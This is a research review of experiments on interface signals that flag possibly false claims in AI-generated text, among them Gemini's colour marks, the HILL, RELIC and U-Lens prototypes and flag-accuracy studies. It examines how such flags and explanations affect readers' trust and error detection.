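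| Colour | Claims | False claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| Orange | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| None | 20 | 3 | 15% |

An uncoloured claim is as likely to be false as a random claim in the original text, so readers should check it as carefully as they would without the tool. The risk may be higher in practice, because the model may be more likely to get a claim wrong when little has been written about it online. If the display showed only the orange marks, the green and uncoloured claims would look alike, and 4 of those 36 would be false (11%). Green marks can therefore help readers choose what to check, provided they understand that a missing colour doesn't mean a claim has passed the check.

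No published experiment seems to have tested how Gemini users interpreted uncoloured text. Some of the programmers who tested highlighted code assumed that unmarked code was fine, but their display had no vouching marks. In the news experiment by Pennycook's team, however, adding "TRUE" stamps made people less willing to share unstamped headlines. Readers may therefore trust an uncoloured sentence when the only coloured one is orange, but doubt it when everything around it is green.

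Li and Aral's experiment with orange and green marks comes closest to testing Google's colours. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings don't show what they thought of the uncoloured sentences.

Google appears to have dropped the double-check feature, or at least stopped documenting it. By April 2026, its help index listed only a page about viewing related sources. In October, that page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, described a "Sources" button that opens a list of links, and it no longer mentioned colours or a double-check button. Not every answer comes with sources. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* still warns that Gemini can present inaccurate information as fact and tells users to double-check what it writes about people. Users have to compare an answer with the linked sources themselves, but the links do not suggest that a sentence has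 passed a check.

### Showing how much of a text is verified

A vouching mark can also cover a whole text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a sidebar that shows how many of a text's claims have been verified, a measure they call provenance density. For a well-supported summary, the sidebar showed the label "High / Verified", a count of five verified claims out of five, and the names of three sources.

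The 81 participants, recruited online, had no expert knowledge of the topics. Each read three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Each person saw one summary with no signal, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with the density sidebar. Some summaries were true, while others contained fluently written inventions, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. The sidebar was always right, because the researchers set it to high for true summaries and to zero for fabricated ones.

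| Display | Fabricated summaries | True summaries | Difference | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 | 6.03 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 | 5.87 |
| Density sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 | 6.01 |

Without a signal, participants could not tell true summaries from fabricated ones. The sidebar helped them do so and did not merely shift overall belief. The last column, calculated from the published ratings, hardly changes between displays, while the difference between true and fabricated summaries grows to more than four points. The effect of the display depended significantly on whether the summary was true (p < 0.001).

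But participants could have separated true from fabricated summaries perfectly while ignoring the text, by giving a high rating whenever the sidebar score was high. The experiment shows that people believe such a sidebar, which is useful if it is right, but not what happens when a fabricated summary gets a high score. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the result as an upper bound and call for tests of wrongly high scores.

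The assignment of topics also distorts the comparison. With no signal, the only true summary was about quantum computing, and the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha. With the sidebar, the only fabricated summary was about matcha. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how believable people found each topic, but the topics are unlikely to explain the whole effect. If the groups were equal in size and the fabricated matcha summary had scored as low as 3.93 without a signal, the fabricated silk summary would have had to score about 8.6.

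Zhang and colleagues argue that "Made with AI" labels unfairly lower trust in accurate text, but the true summaries in their experiment scored higher with the banner than without it. The banner was the same on true and fabricated summaries, so it didn't help readers tell them apart. The 1.66-point difference may come from the topics or from more careful reading, and the design cannot separate the two.

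### Would a real density score work?

Zhang and colleagues separately tested an automatic version of the score on 200 answers by GPT-4o-mini. Their program splits an answer into claims and searches the web for each one. It gives more weight to reputable sites and to search results that contain the claim's capitalised words, such as names. It then lowers the total if five answers to the same question contradict each other.

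GPT-4o labeled 41 of the answers as hallucinated. The density score separated these from the others with an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Without the adjustment for contradictions, the AUROC fell to 0.47, while using contradictions alone gave 0.60.

The program matches capitalised words, which helps explain the poor result. A page that debunks a myth usually contains the same names as a page that repeats it, so the program can count both as support. Of the 200 answers, 150 were to questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. These had an average density score of 0.79, above the 0.7 that the researchers treat as high trust, even though GPT-4o judged a quarter of them to be hallucinated. A sidebar based on this score would often mark false answers as trustworthy, and it would do harm if readers believed it as readily as they believed the perfect one.

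A low score can also mislead. A recent discovery or a tradition recorded only in oral history may have few web sources, and Zhang and colleagues warn that readers may take "unverified" to mean "untrue". Google's orange marks carried the same risk because Google used them both when its search found nothing about a claim and when it found reason to doubt the claim.

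## Prototype assistants that mark uncertain passages: HILL, RELIC and U-Lens

Programmers could run highlighted code and translators could reread the original, but someone reading an AI answer may have nothing else to check a marked claim against. Three research prototypes offer help with checking. *HILL* (Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of ChatGPT that highlights suspected errors and lists web links. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that shows where a model's other answers to the same question disagree. The newest, *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, July 2026), ranks the doubtful points in a long answer and suggests how to check each one.

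| Prototype | Open evidence | See alternative answers | Ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILL | Web links suggested by ChatGPT | No | Regenerate the answer or type a follow-up |
| RELIC | Sentences from the model's other answers | Yes, with the number of answers behind each | Select a passage to compare it with the other answers, or edit the text and get new marks |
| U-Lens | Advice on what to look up | Other possible interpretations, in the detailed view | Advice on what to ask the same model or another one |

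None of the three teams planted errors for participants to find, and their user studies had between 5 and 18 people. The studies therefore cannot establish what share of errors readers catch, which requires a known number of errors and enough readers to average out individual differences. They do show how participants used the tools and what they thought of them.

### HILL: ChatGPT checks its own answer

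Leiser's team began by having nine people each try three mock-ups of ChatGPT, each with a different set of features. Six people named a drop-down list of source links among the most helpful features, and five named a slider for setting the minimum confidence of an answer. Seven saw no purpose in a pop-up disclaimer, mostly because they already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Coloured marks on doubtful passages ranked far higher than hedged wording such as "To my knowledge". The finished tool had source links, coloured marks and a confidence score, but no slider, because it was unclear how to build one.

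HILL gets an answer from GPT-3.5, then sends the same model further requests to suggest web pages that support the answer, list factual errors and subjective statements in it, and rate its accuracy from 0 to 100. HILL highlights the listed statements and discards links that don't open, which were about half of the links in early trials. Half of HILL's overall confidence score comes from the model's accuracy rating and 30% from the number of highlighted statements. The rest depends on the links and on ratings for political slant and paid content.

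The researchers tested the marks on 128 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset. Half could not be answered from the dataset's texts, often because they contained a false assumption.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 24 | 28 |
| No flag | 14 | 62 |

Flags appeared in 63% of wrong answers (recall), and 46% of flagged answers were wrong (precision). Of the unflagged answers, 18% were wrong, compared with 30% of all answers. These figures are for whole answers, so a wrong answer counted as detected even if the flag was on a true statement in it.

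The confidence score was much less informative, averaging 83.8 for correct answers and 82.4 for wrong ones. The formula helps explain this, because a single highlighted error lowers the score by only 7.5 points. An answer with one such error, a self-rating of 90, two working links and no sign of bias would still score about 84. Yet in five interviews about HILL, many participants considered the score the most important feature.

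The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, which was larger, also gives little reason to rely on a single score. One group saw one uncertainty score for each answer. These participants became less confident in their own decisions, but their accuracy was not significantly different from that of people who saw no score (61.7% versus 65.7%).

In a separate survey, 17 people rated the validity of HILL at 6.00 out of 7 and that of ChatGPT at 4.82, although ChatGPT writes HILL's answers. They also said they would be less critical of statements presented as facts by HILL than by ChatGPT (3.76 against 5.12). Leiser and colleagues warn that this could increase overreliance when HILL misses an error. Sixteen of the 17 agreed that HILL made facts easier to check, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone checked more.

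The five interviewees watched videos of HILL but did not use it. One said that a low score would make them reassess an answer, and another said they would look at the highlighted errors first and then at the sources. A link to Wikipedia raised one person's confidence because they wrongly assumed that the answer had come from that page. ChatGPT had suggested the link after writing the answer, and HILL had checked only that the page opened.

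### RELIC: comparing an answer with 20 others

People rarely compare many answers by hand. In a preliminary study by Cheng and colleagues, five people checked facts by generating answers repeatedly, but none generated more than five per question. One said that comparing more than three was too difficult.

RELIC automates the comparison. A language model breaks the first answer into simple claims and turns each into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?" A second program looks for a reply to the question in each of the other answers, and a third groups replies that mean the same thing. A small bar above each key term shows how many answers support it (blue), contradict it (orange) or don't mention it (blank). Clicking the bar opens a list of alternatives, and choosing one shows the sentences it came from.

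Ten people used RELIC to check a biography that the older model InstructGPT had written of Don Featherstone, the creator of the pink plastic flamingo. One participant found other birth years in some of the alternative answers but kept 1936 because more than half gave that year. The same person changed "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts" because an alternative answer named another town in the state. All ten edited the text more than once and compared the marks before and after.

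Several participants made doubtful claims vaguer, much as IBM's software did. One changed the year of Featherstone's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame from 2007 to "2000s", because every alternative was later than 2000. This edit works if only the year is wrong, but if the model had invented the induction, the more serious error would remain.

Cheng and colleagues do not report how many edits corrected an error and how many removed something true. The study also has no baseline, because nobody checked the biography without RELIC. Participants disagreed about what it meant when other answers did not mention a claim. Two would remove a claim that was absent from most of the other answers, while another would keep a minor detail as long as nothing contradicted it.

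A separate test of the detector suggests that deleting every poorly supported claim would also remove many true ones. In biographies by ChatGPT, true claims were supported by 63% of the other answers on average, and false claims by 28%. Support for the true claims varied widely, however, and many had little. The detector's AUROC was 0.76 for ChatGPT, compared with 0.86 for InstructGPT.

Claims with high support could also be wrong. The researchers examined the claims labelled false that had the most support and found that many were true. That left 91 real errors by InstructGPT and 37 by ChatGPT. In 40 of InstructGPT's errors, the model had described the wrong person. Others were wrong numbers or outdated facts.

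One participant's favourite feature was editing the text, and they said, "I felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue." This is worrying because blue means only that the model's other answers are consistent with the edited text. Three of the ten participants wanted evidence from outside the model as well.

### U-Lens: from a doubtful point to a way of checking it

Before designing U-Lens, Mei's team asked 12 people to read AI-written texts and highlight whatever seemed doubtful. The highlights ranged from single dates to whole passages. Some doubts were about whether two statements were consistent. For example, one reader asked how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968.

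U-Lens marks words or phrases, sentences, longer passages, and possible contradictions within or between sentences. For the first three, a small statistical model estimates the chance that the text is unsupported, using signals such as token probability. The researchers trained it on labels from GPT-5.4, which had searched the web to check the text. A language model looks for contradictions, and U-Lens ranks them by that model's confidence in each one. A possible contradiction does not show that either statement is false.

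The marks appear in the answer and in a list beside it, which puts the highest priority first. Clicking a mark opens a card that describes what could be wrong and what evidence would help. The card also recommends an action, such as searching the web, asking the same model for clarification, comparing another model's answer, postponing the decision or dropping the claim. It gives a reason and an estimate of the effort involved. Users can hide low-priority marks and choose how much detail the cards contain.

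Mei and colleagues tested the design with 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26. Each person checked two AI-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They used U-Lens for one text and a simpler display for the other, which used the same statistical model to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The texts contained errors that the AI had made on its own, which the researchers identified with software and a manual check.

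Participants had to make exactly five checks per text. For each check, they could open a Wikipedia page chosen by the researchers, ask the original model or another one, postpone the decision, or judge the claim from their own knowledge. Because the number of checks was fixed, the study measured how well people chose what to check but could not show whether U-Lens makes them check more.

| Average result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
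|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without errors, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Minutes from choosing an action to recording a judgement | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 3.83 | 2.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. People also reported less effort with U-Lens, but did not feel significantly less rushed or more successful.

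The published averages allow a rough count of the errors people recognised. Several of these averages, including the 0.13, are impossible with 18 people but possible with 16, so two people's records may be missing. Sixteen people would have made 80 checks with each display. With U-Lens, 78 of these were on real errors and 58 led to a correct judgement. Only two checks were on anything else, so at least 56 of the correct judgements were about real errors, or 3.5 per person. With sentence labels, people made 50 correct judgements in total, so they recognised at most 3.1 errors each. U-Lens seems to have helped people recognise more errors with the same number of checks.

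People using U-Lens often checked a real error and still did not recognise it. By the same arithmetic, at most two of their 22 incorrect judgements were about text without errors, so at least 20 were missed errors.

Of the marked points that U-Lens users inspected, 92% contained errors, a higher share than one would expect from the detector's own test results. In a separate test on other texts, only 19% of the scored words, sentences and passages were unsupported, and the detector's AUROC was 0.73. A detector with those results would normally rank many correct statements near the top of the list. The researchers chose the study texts from a larger pool, excluding those with almost no errors or far too many, and the marks may have worked unusually well on those they kept. They do not report the precision or recall of the marks on these texts.

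It is also unclear which part of U-Lens helped. It had smaller marks than the sentence labels, and it added a ranking, explanations and recommended actions. People followed the main recommendation in 43 of 90 checks. In interviews, 10 of the 18 said U-Lens helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page, and eight thought the explanations were too long or repetitive.

### What U-Lens users said about unmarked text

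Thirteen participants said U-Lens had drawn their attention to details they would have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. But six worried that focusing on the marks weakened their understanding of the whole text or led them to overlook the rest. One said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, when not in a hurry, would spend extra time looking for problems U-Lens had missed.

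These are comments, and the study did not measure how many unmarked errors people noticed. People had only five checks, so skipping unmarked text was also sensible. The questionnaires also did not measure trust in the AI directly. People rated U-Lens higher than the sentence labels for helping them deal with uncertainty (5.69 versus 3.08 out of 7), but they could value that help without trusting the answer more.

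### Does an easy way to check lead to more checking?

One of HILL's interviewees said that they checked doubtful answers by asking ChatGPT the same question in a new window. This is convenient, but it cannot expose the confident hallucinations that Zhang and colleagues describe, because the model repeats them every time. Some U-Lens users were more cautious, including one who avoided asking the original model because it might "force an explanation that it is correct". Overall, U-Lens users most often chose Wikipedia for checking.

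People may not open evidence even when it is one click away. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 26 creative professionals developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. Each worked once with ordinary numbered citations and once with an added green, yellow or red underline showing how closely each quotation matched its source. Clicking the underline opened the document at the quoted passage.

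| Average per person | Citations only | With coloured underlines |
|---|---|---|
| Times the pointer rested on a citation or underline | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Documents opened | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 |

Trust increased significantly (p = 0.036), but the increase in documents opened was not significant (p = 0.256). The sixfold rise in pointer movements overstates the change in checking, because 95% of the movements were over underlines, which the other version lacked. But people rested the pointer on each red underline far more often than on each green one, so the colours directed their attention.

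Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 quotations with yellow or red underlines and confirmed that 79 were faulty, many of them invented or attributed to the wrong source. They did not review the other 1,256, so the number of faulty quotations with green underlines is unknown. Even an exact quotation could come from an unreliable or outdated document. One participant complained that answers about hydrogen were misleading and factually wrong.

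## Error types, explanations and wrong flags in a 2026 document-answering experiment

Kamei and colleagues added the parts of a flag one at a time to find out which ones help readers. They first marked where an error might be, then used colour to show its type, and finally attached a written reason.

### Building up a flag in steps

The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 samples of internal documents from a fictional company, so that nobody could answer questions about them from memory. GPT-5 also answered a query about each sample. The researchers inserted up to two errors into each answer, one that contradicted the documents and one that the documents did not support. They left 37 answers free of both.

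One answer described how the company connects its cloud networks. According to the documents, connections normally run through a central hub, and direct links are for limited uses only. One inserted sentence contradicted this and presented direct links as the standard. Another added a plan to phase out direct links after a change in the company's audit rules, which the documents never mention. Readers can check the first error by finding the right passage, but they have to search all the documents to confirm that nothing supports the second.

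GPT-5 then checked each sentence against the documents, and all the flagged displays used the same verdicts.

| Display | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Plain text | The answer without marks |
| One colour | All suspect sentences highlighted alike |
| Two colours | Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences |
| Two colours with explanations | The same, with a quotation from the documents and a reason for each flag below the answer |

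Twelve people each worked through 20 answers per display, 960 trials in total. They had five minutes per answer to complete three multiple-choice questions about what the documents said, and could open the documents with a button. The researchers told them that a highlighted sentence was not necessarily wrong.

| Average result | Plain text | One colour | Two colours | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
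| All questions answered correctly | 78.1% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| Questions about contradicted claims | 70.1% | 80.0% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Questions about unsupported claims | 72.1% | 80.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Questions about correct statements | 89.9% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| Documents opened per 20 answers | 9.33 | 10.83 | 12.25 | 9.08 |
| Seconds per answer, if finished in time | 152.8 | 153.2 | 161.5 | 165.7 |
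| Ran out of time | 9.2% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 12.1% |

All three flagged displays were clearly better than plain text (p < 0.001). Of the individual steps, only going from no flags to one colour made a statistically clear difference (p = 0.002). Adding a second colour may have helped a little (p = 0.17), and adding explanations had no measurable effect (p = 0.84). Explanations may still have helped or hurt, since the published margin of error is wide enough for them to have lowered accuracy from 87.5% to about 82% or raised it to about 91%.

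After adjusting for differences between people and items, the researchers estimated that readers who finished in time took 11% longer with two colours than with one (p = 0.005).

Participants opened the documents most often with two colours and least often with explanations, but the evidence for a real difference is weak (p = 0.06). Some wrote that the explanations saved effort or served as excerpts from the documents. Skipping the document did no harm if the explanation quoted the right passage.

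### A detector that missed nothing

The published results allow a count of what GPT-5 flagged across all 100 answers, including 20 that the researchers kept for a follow-up.

| GPT-5's verdict | Contradicted sentences | Unsupported sentences | Correct sentences | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the documents | 48 | 2 | 2 | 96% |
| Cannot be verified | 0 | 54 | 17 | 76% |
| No flag | 0 | 0 | 482 | 0% |

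GPT-5 flagged all 104 wrong sentences and 19 of the 501 correct ones, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 85%. Readers with flags did slightly better on questions about correct statements, so the flags do not seem to have distracted them from the rest of the answer. But every unflagged sentence was correct, so the main experiment provides almost no evidence about how readers handle errors that the model fails to flag.

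Two colours might also help because a "contradicts" flag was almost always right, while about a quarter of the "cannot be verified" flags were false alarms. Readers could use the colours to judge how far to trust a flag as well as what kind of error to look for, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A designer could also show confidence in each flag directly. In the audit of answers about heart treatment, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, 56.4% of the points flagged in all four experimental arms were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

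Few detectors do as well as this one did. GPT-5 both wrote and checked the answers, and the researchers scored its checks against the labels they had used to construct the errors, without an independent review. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker for published research papers had similar precision, 83.2%, but found only 60% of the 90 mistakes that study's researchers had inserted.

The inserted errors may also have been easier to catch than natural ones. In the published example, the answer states the correct fact about the central hub and then contradicts it in the next sentence. The flag shows which of the two statements to reject, so a reader could get the question right without opening the documents. In the heart-treatment audit, two-thirds of the confirmed hallucinations were errors in a numeric threshold or in the strength or logic of a recommendation, and an answer that gives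 only the wrong threshold has no contradiction to alert the reader.

### Liking the display that adds no accuracy

After trying all four displays, participants ranked them by usefulness, and displays with more information ranked higher (p < 0.001). The display with explanations ranked highest, although explanations had not improved accuracy. The fullest colouring had also ranked highest in the IBM study.

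Kamei and colleagues call this a performance-perception gap. The gap is between averages, because they did not test whether the people who liked explanations most gained least from them. The ranking also forced people to put one display above another even if they found the two equally useful. The preference for explanations could be sensible, because with explanations people scored about as well as with two colours alone and opened fewer documents, though they were no faster.

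Trust ratings during the experiment did not differ clearly between displays. They were highest with explanations, at 5.08 out of 7, compared with 4.33 for plain text. Participants reported reading the answers most critically with the two-colour display. With only 12 participants, both patterns could be due to chance.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) reports an experiment in which 136 participants judged AI answers to questions about short passages. Half the answers were wrong. Some groups saw written explanations, others saw highlights on the words in the passage that supported the answer or had influenced the model, and two groups saw no explanation. Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations did worse at the task. Those shown the lowest-rated highlights, produced by a technique called integrated gradients, performed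 best. The two groups without explanations did better than groups shown any of several common types.

The differences in performance between the groups were not statistically significant. The negative link with trust is partly due to the design, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge. Half of the answers were wrong, which gave suspicious people an advantage that would shrink with a more accurate model. Designers still face the "dilemma" the paper describes, because an explanation that makes an answer more convincing does more damage when the answer is wrong.

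### Does a reason help readers judge an answer?

In Kamei's experiment, explanations accompanied flags that were nearly always right. In most other experiments, explanations accompany the AI's answer, which may be wrong, and the results are mixed.

In an online experiment with 97 people, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2025, *Fact or Fiction*) found that "factual" and "analogical" explanations improved the detection of false answers but took more time and mental effort. A later paper by the same group, *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, describes a customer-service prototype that gives an idea of what these terms mean. There, a factual explanation shows the sources behind an answer and an analogical one shows similar cases from the company's database, so both give the reader something to compare the answer with.

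An explanation that only argues for the answer works differently. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, with responses from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. They varied whether the response included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems their participants could not check. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged AI solutions to problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Half of the solutions were wrong. The displays included the bare solution and the model's "reasoning trace", the text it generates while working towards an answer.

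The table shows how often people agreed with right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers in Palod's experiment are calculated from the published precision and recall of people's judgements.

| Experiment | Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Kim | With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Kim | With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
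| Kim | With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod | Answer only | 60.9% | 53% |
| Palod | Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% |
| Palod | Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% |
| Palod | Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% |
| Palod | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% |

In both experiments, explanations that supported the answer made people accept more right answers and somewhat more wrong ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions for their surprising answers, which is why people shown only the answer agreed more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

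Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference. Their results don't fully support this. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2, and people who saw them judged 60.4% of the solutions correctly, the same as people who saw both sides. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for people who saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest for those who saw both sides (40.9%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the six-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be chance.

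*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had already proposed explanations that argue both sides as a remedy for overreliance in fact-checking. According to a later literature review by Google DeepMind researchers, such explanations reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

Sources had the most useful effect in Kim's experiment because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. People clicked on a source in only about 28% of the responses that had sources and no explanation, but 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the AI when the linked pages contradicted it. The pages were real and mostly accurate, so the experiment tested sources under favourable conditions.

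An explanation can also expose an error. One response stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

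### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the most informative test of which part of an explanation misleads people. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, with help from an AI assistant that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least sure, where its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

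Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, people who saw the evidence judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Also showing the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but people did significantly worse than those without help when it was wrong (p < 0.001). These two effects roughly cancelled out.

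In a later round, after the workers had improved with practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy (p = 0.004). The better proofreaders in Galletta's study had similarly done worse when Word missed an error.

Two other experiments had similar results. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared retrieved passages with explanations written by a language model. Both made checking more efficient, but the explanations increased reliance on the AI and were associated with poorer detection of its errors, while the passages tended to make people too sceptical. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

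The evidence for a calculated figure is the calculation itself. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) let readers point at a number in a chatbot's report and see the steps behind it. In their example, a chatbot reported that 31.3% of an online shop's users left between adding something to a cart and checking out. The steps show that 67.3% of all mobile visitors from South Africa added something to a cart and 36% reached the checkout. The 31.3% is the difference between these two figures, so it is a share of all those visitors. Of the visitors who added something to a cart, about 47% (31.3/67.3) left before the checkout.

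Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with these steps than without any explanation. In the second, which included errors, they rated the wrong claims as less accurate with the steps than with program code or no explanation. People were rating single claims, but in both experiments the steps shifted their ratings in the correct direction.

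Kamei's explanation panel included both a quotation and an argument that the sentence was wrong. Because the flags were so accurate, the argument had little chance to mislead readers. On a false alarm, it could lead readers to reject a true claim, much as a verdict with reasoning misled the workers in Jain's experiment. Nineteen false alarms across 100 answers were too few to test this, and the follow-up experiment with wrong flags did not include explanations.

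### When the flags are wrong

In the follow-up, the same 12 people read 20 more answers in the two-colour display. The researchers flipped the flags on ten of these answers, so that correct sentences carried a warning and wrong sentences did not. An average answer had six sentences, one of them wrong, so flipping every label would colour about five correct sentences and leave the error unmarked.

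People answered 78.6% of questions correctly on the flipped items and 90.0% on the others (p = 0.04). With 360 answers in each group, that is about 41 more mistakes on the flipped items. People did not clearly open more documents or take longer on those items, so there is no sign that they noticed something was wrong and checked more carefully.

Harder questions alone could explain some of the gap, because the ten flipped answers were different from the ten unflipped ones and the researchers had not matched them for difficulty. Everyone also did the follow-up last, after 80 other answers. They may have been tired, and they had learned from 60 of those answers that the flags were nearly always right. People who saw wrong flags from the start might be more careful.

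Across all 20 answers, accuracy was 84.3%, not clearly lower than the 87.5% with normal flags (p = 0.23). Accuracy on the flipped items was about the same as with plain text in the main experiment. If the items were equally hard, flipped flags cancelled the benefit of flagging but didn't make people less accurate than they would have been without flags. People could open the documents with one click, which probably limited the harm.

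### False alarms or missed errors?

Flipping labels creates both false alarms and missed errors, so the results cannot show which did the harm. Shenoy and colleagues' simulated translation detectors have the same limitation, because their labels were flipped in both directions, more often for nouns and other kinds of word that a real detector tended to get wrong.

Meyer and Koch (2016), in *Computer-assisted stylistic revision with incomplete and noisy feedback*, looked separately for needless changes and neglected flaws. They asked 26 native German speakers to improve the style of two texts of about 200 words, a news report on the first iPad and an encyclopedia article on pythons. The researchers had introduced eight flaws, such as a slang term for killing in the sentence about how pythons deal with their prey. Fifteen people saw highlights with short messages on some of the flaws and on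 three phrases that needed no change. The other 11 worked without highlights. Meyer and Koch then compared the two groups phrase by phrase.

Meyer and Koch concluded that precision matters more than recall. They also cite an earlier experiment by Nagata and Nakatani, in which 26 language learners improved most when automatic feedback on their grammar favoured precision over recall. This evidence applies poorly to hallucinations. Meyer and Koch's experiment was, by their own description, a pilot study, and it tested only a few phrases. Nagata and Nakatani measured what people learned, not how many errors remained in a text. A missed slang expression also does less harm than a wrong dose or date.

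The spelling and mammogram experiments don't settle the question either. Gadala's team found little difference on average between the two kinds of mistake, while the mammogram results suggest that missed errors can do serious harm. The answer probably depends on which errors readers would have found without help and whether they can check a false alarm.

Users' complaints are a poor guide to whether false alarms or missed errors are the worse problem. People who check a false alarm discover that the flag was wrong, but missed errors are usually found only by people who check every sentence, flagged or not, as some translators in *QE4PE* did.
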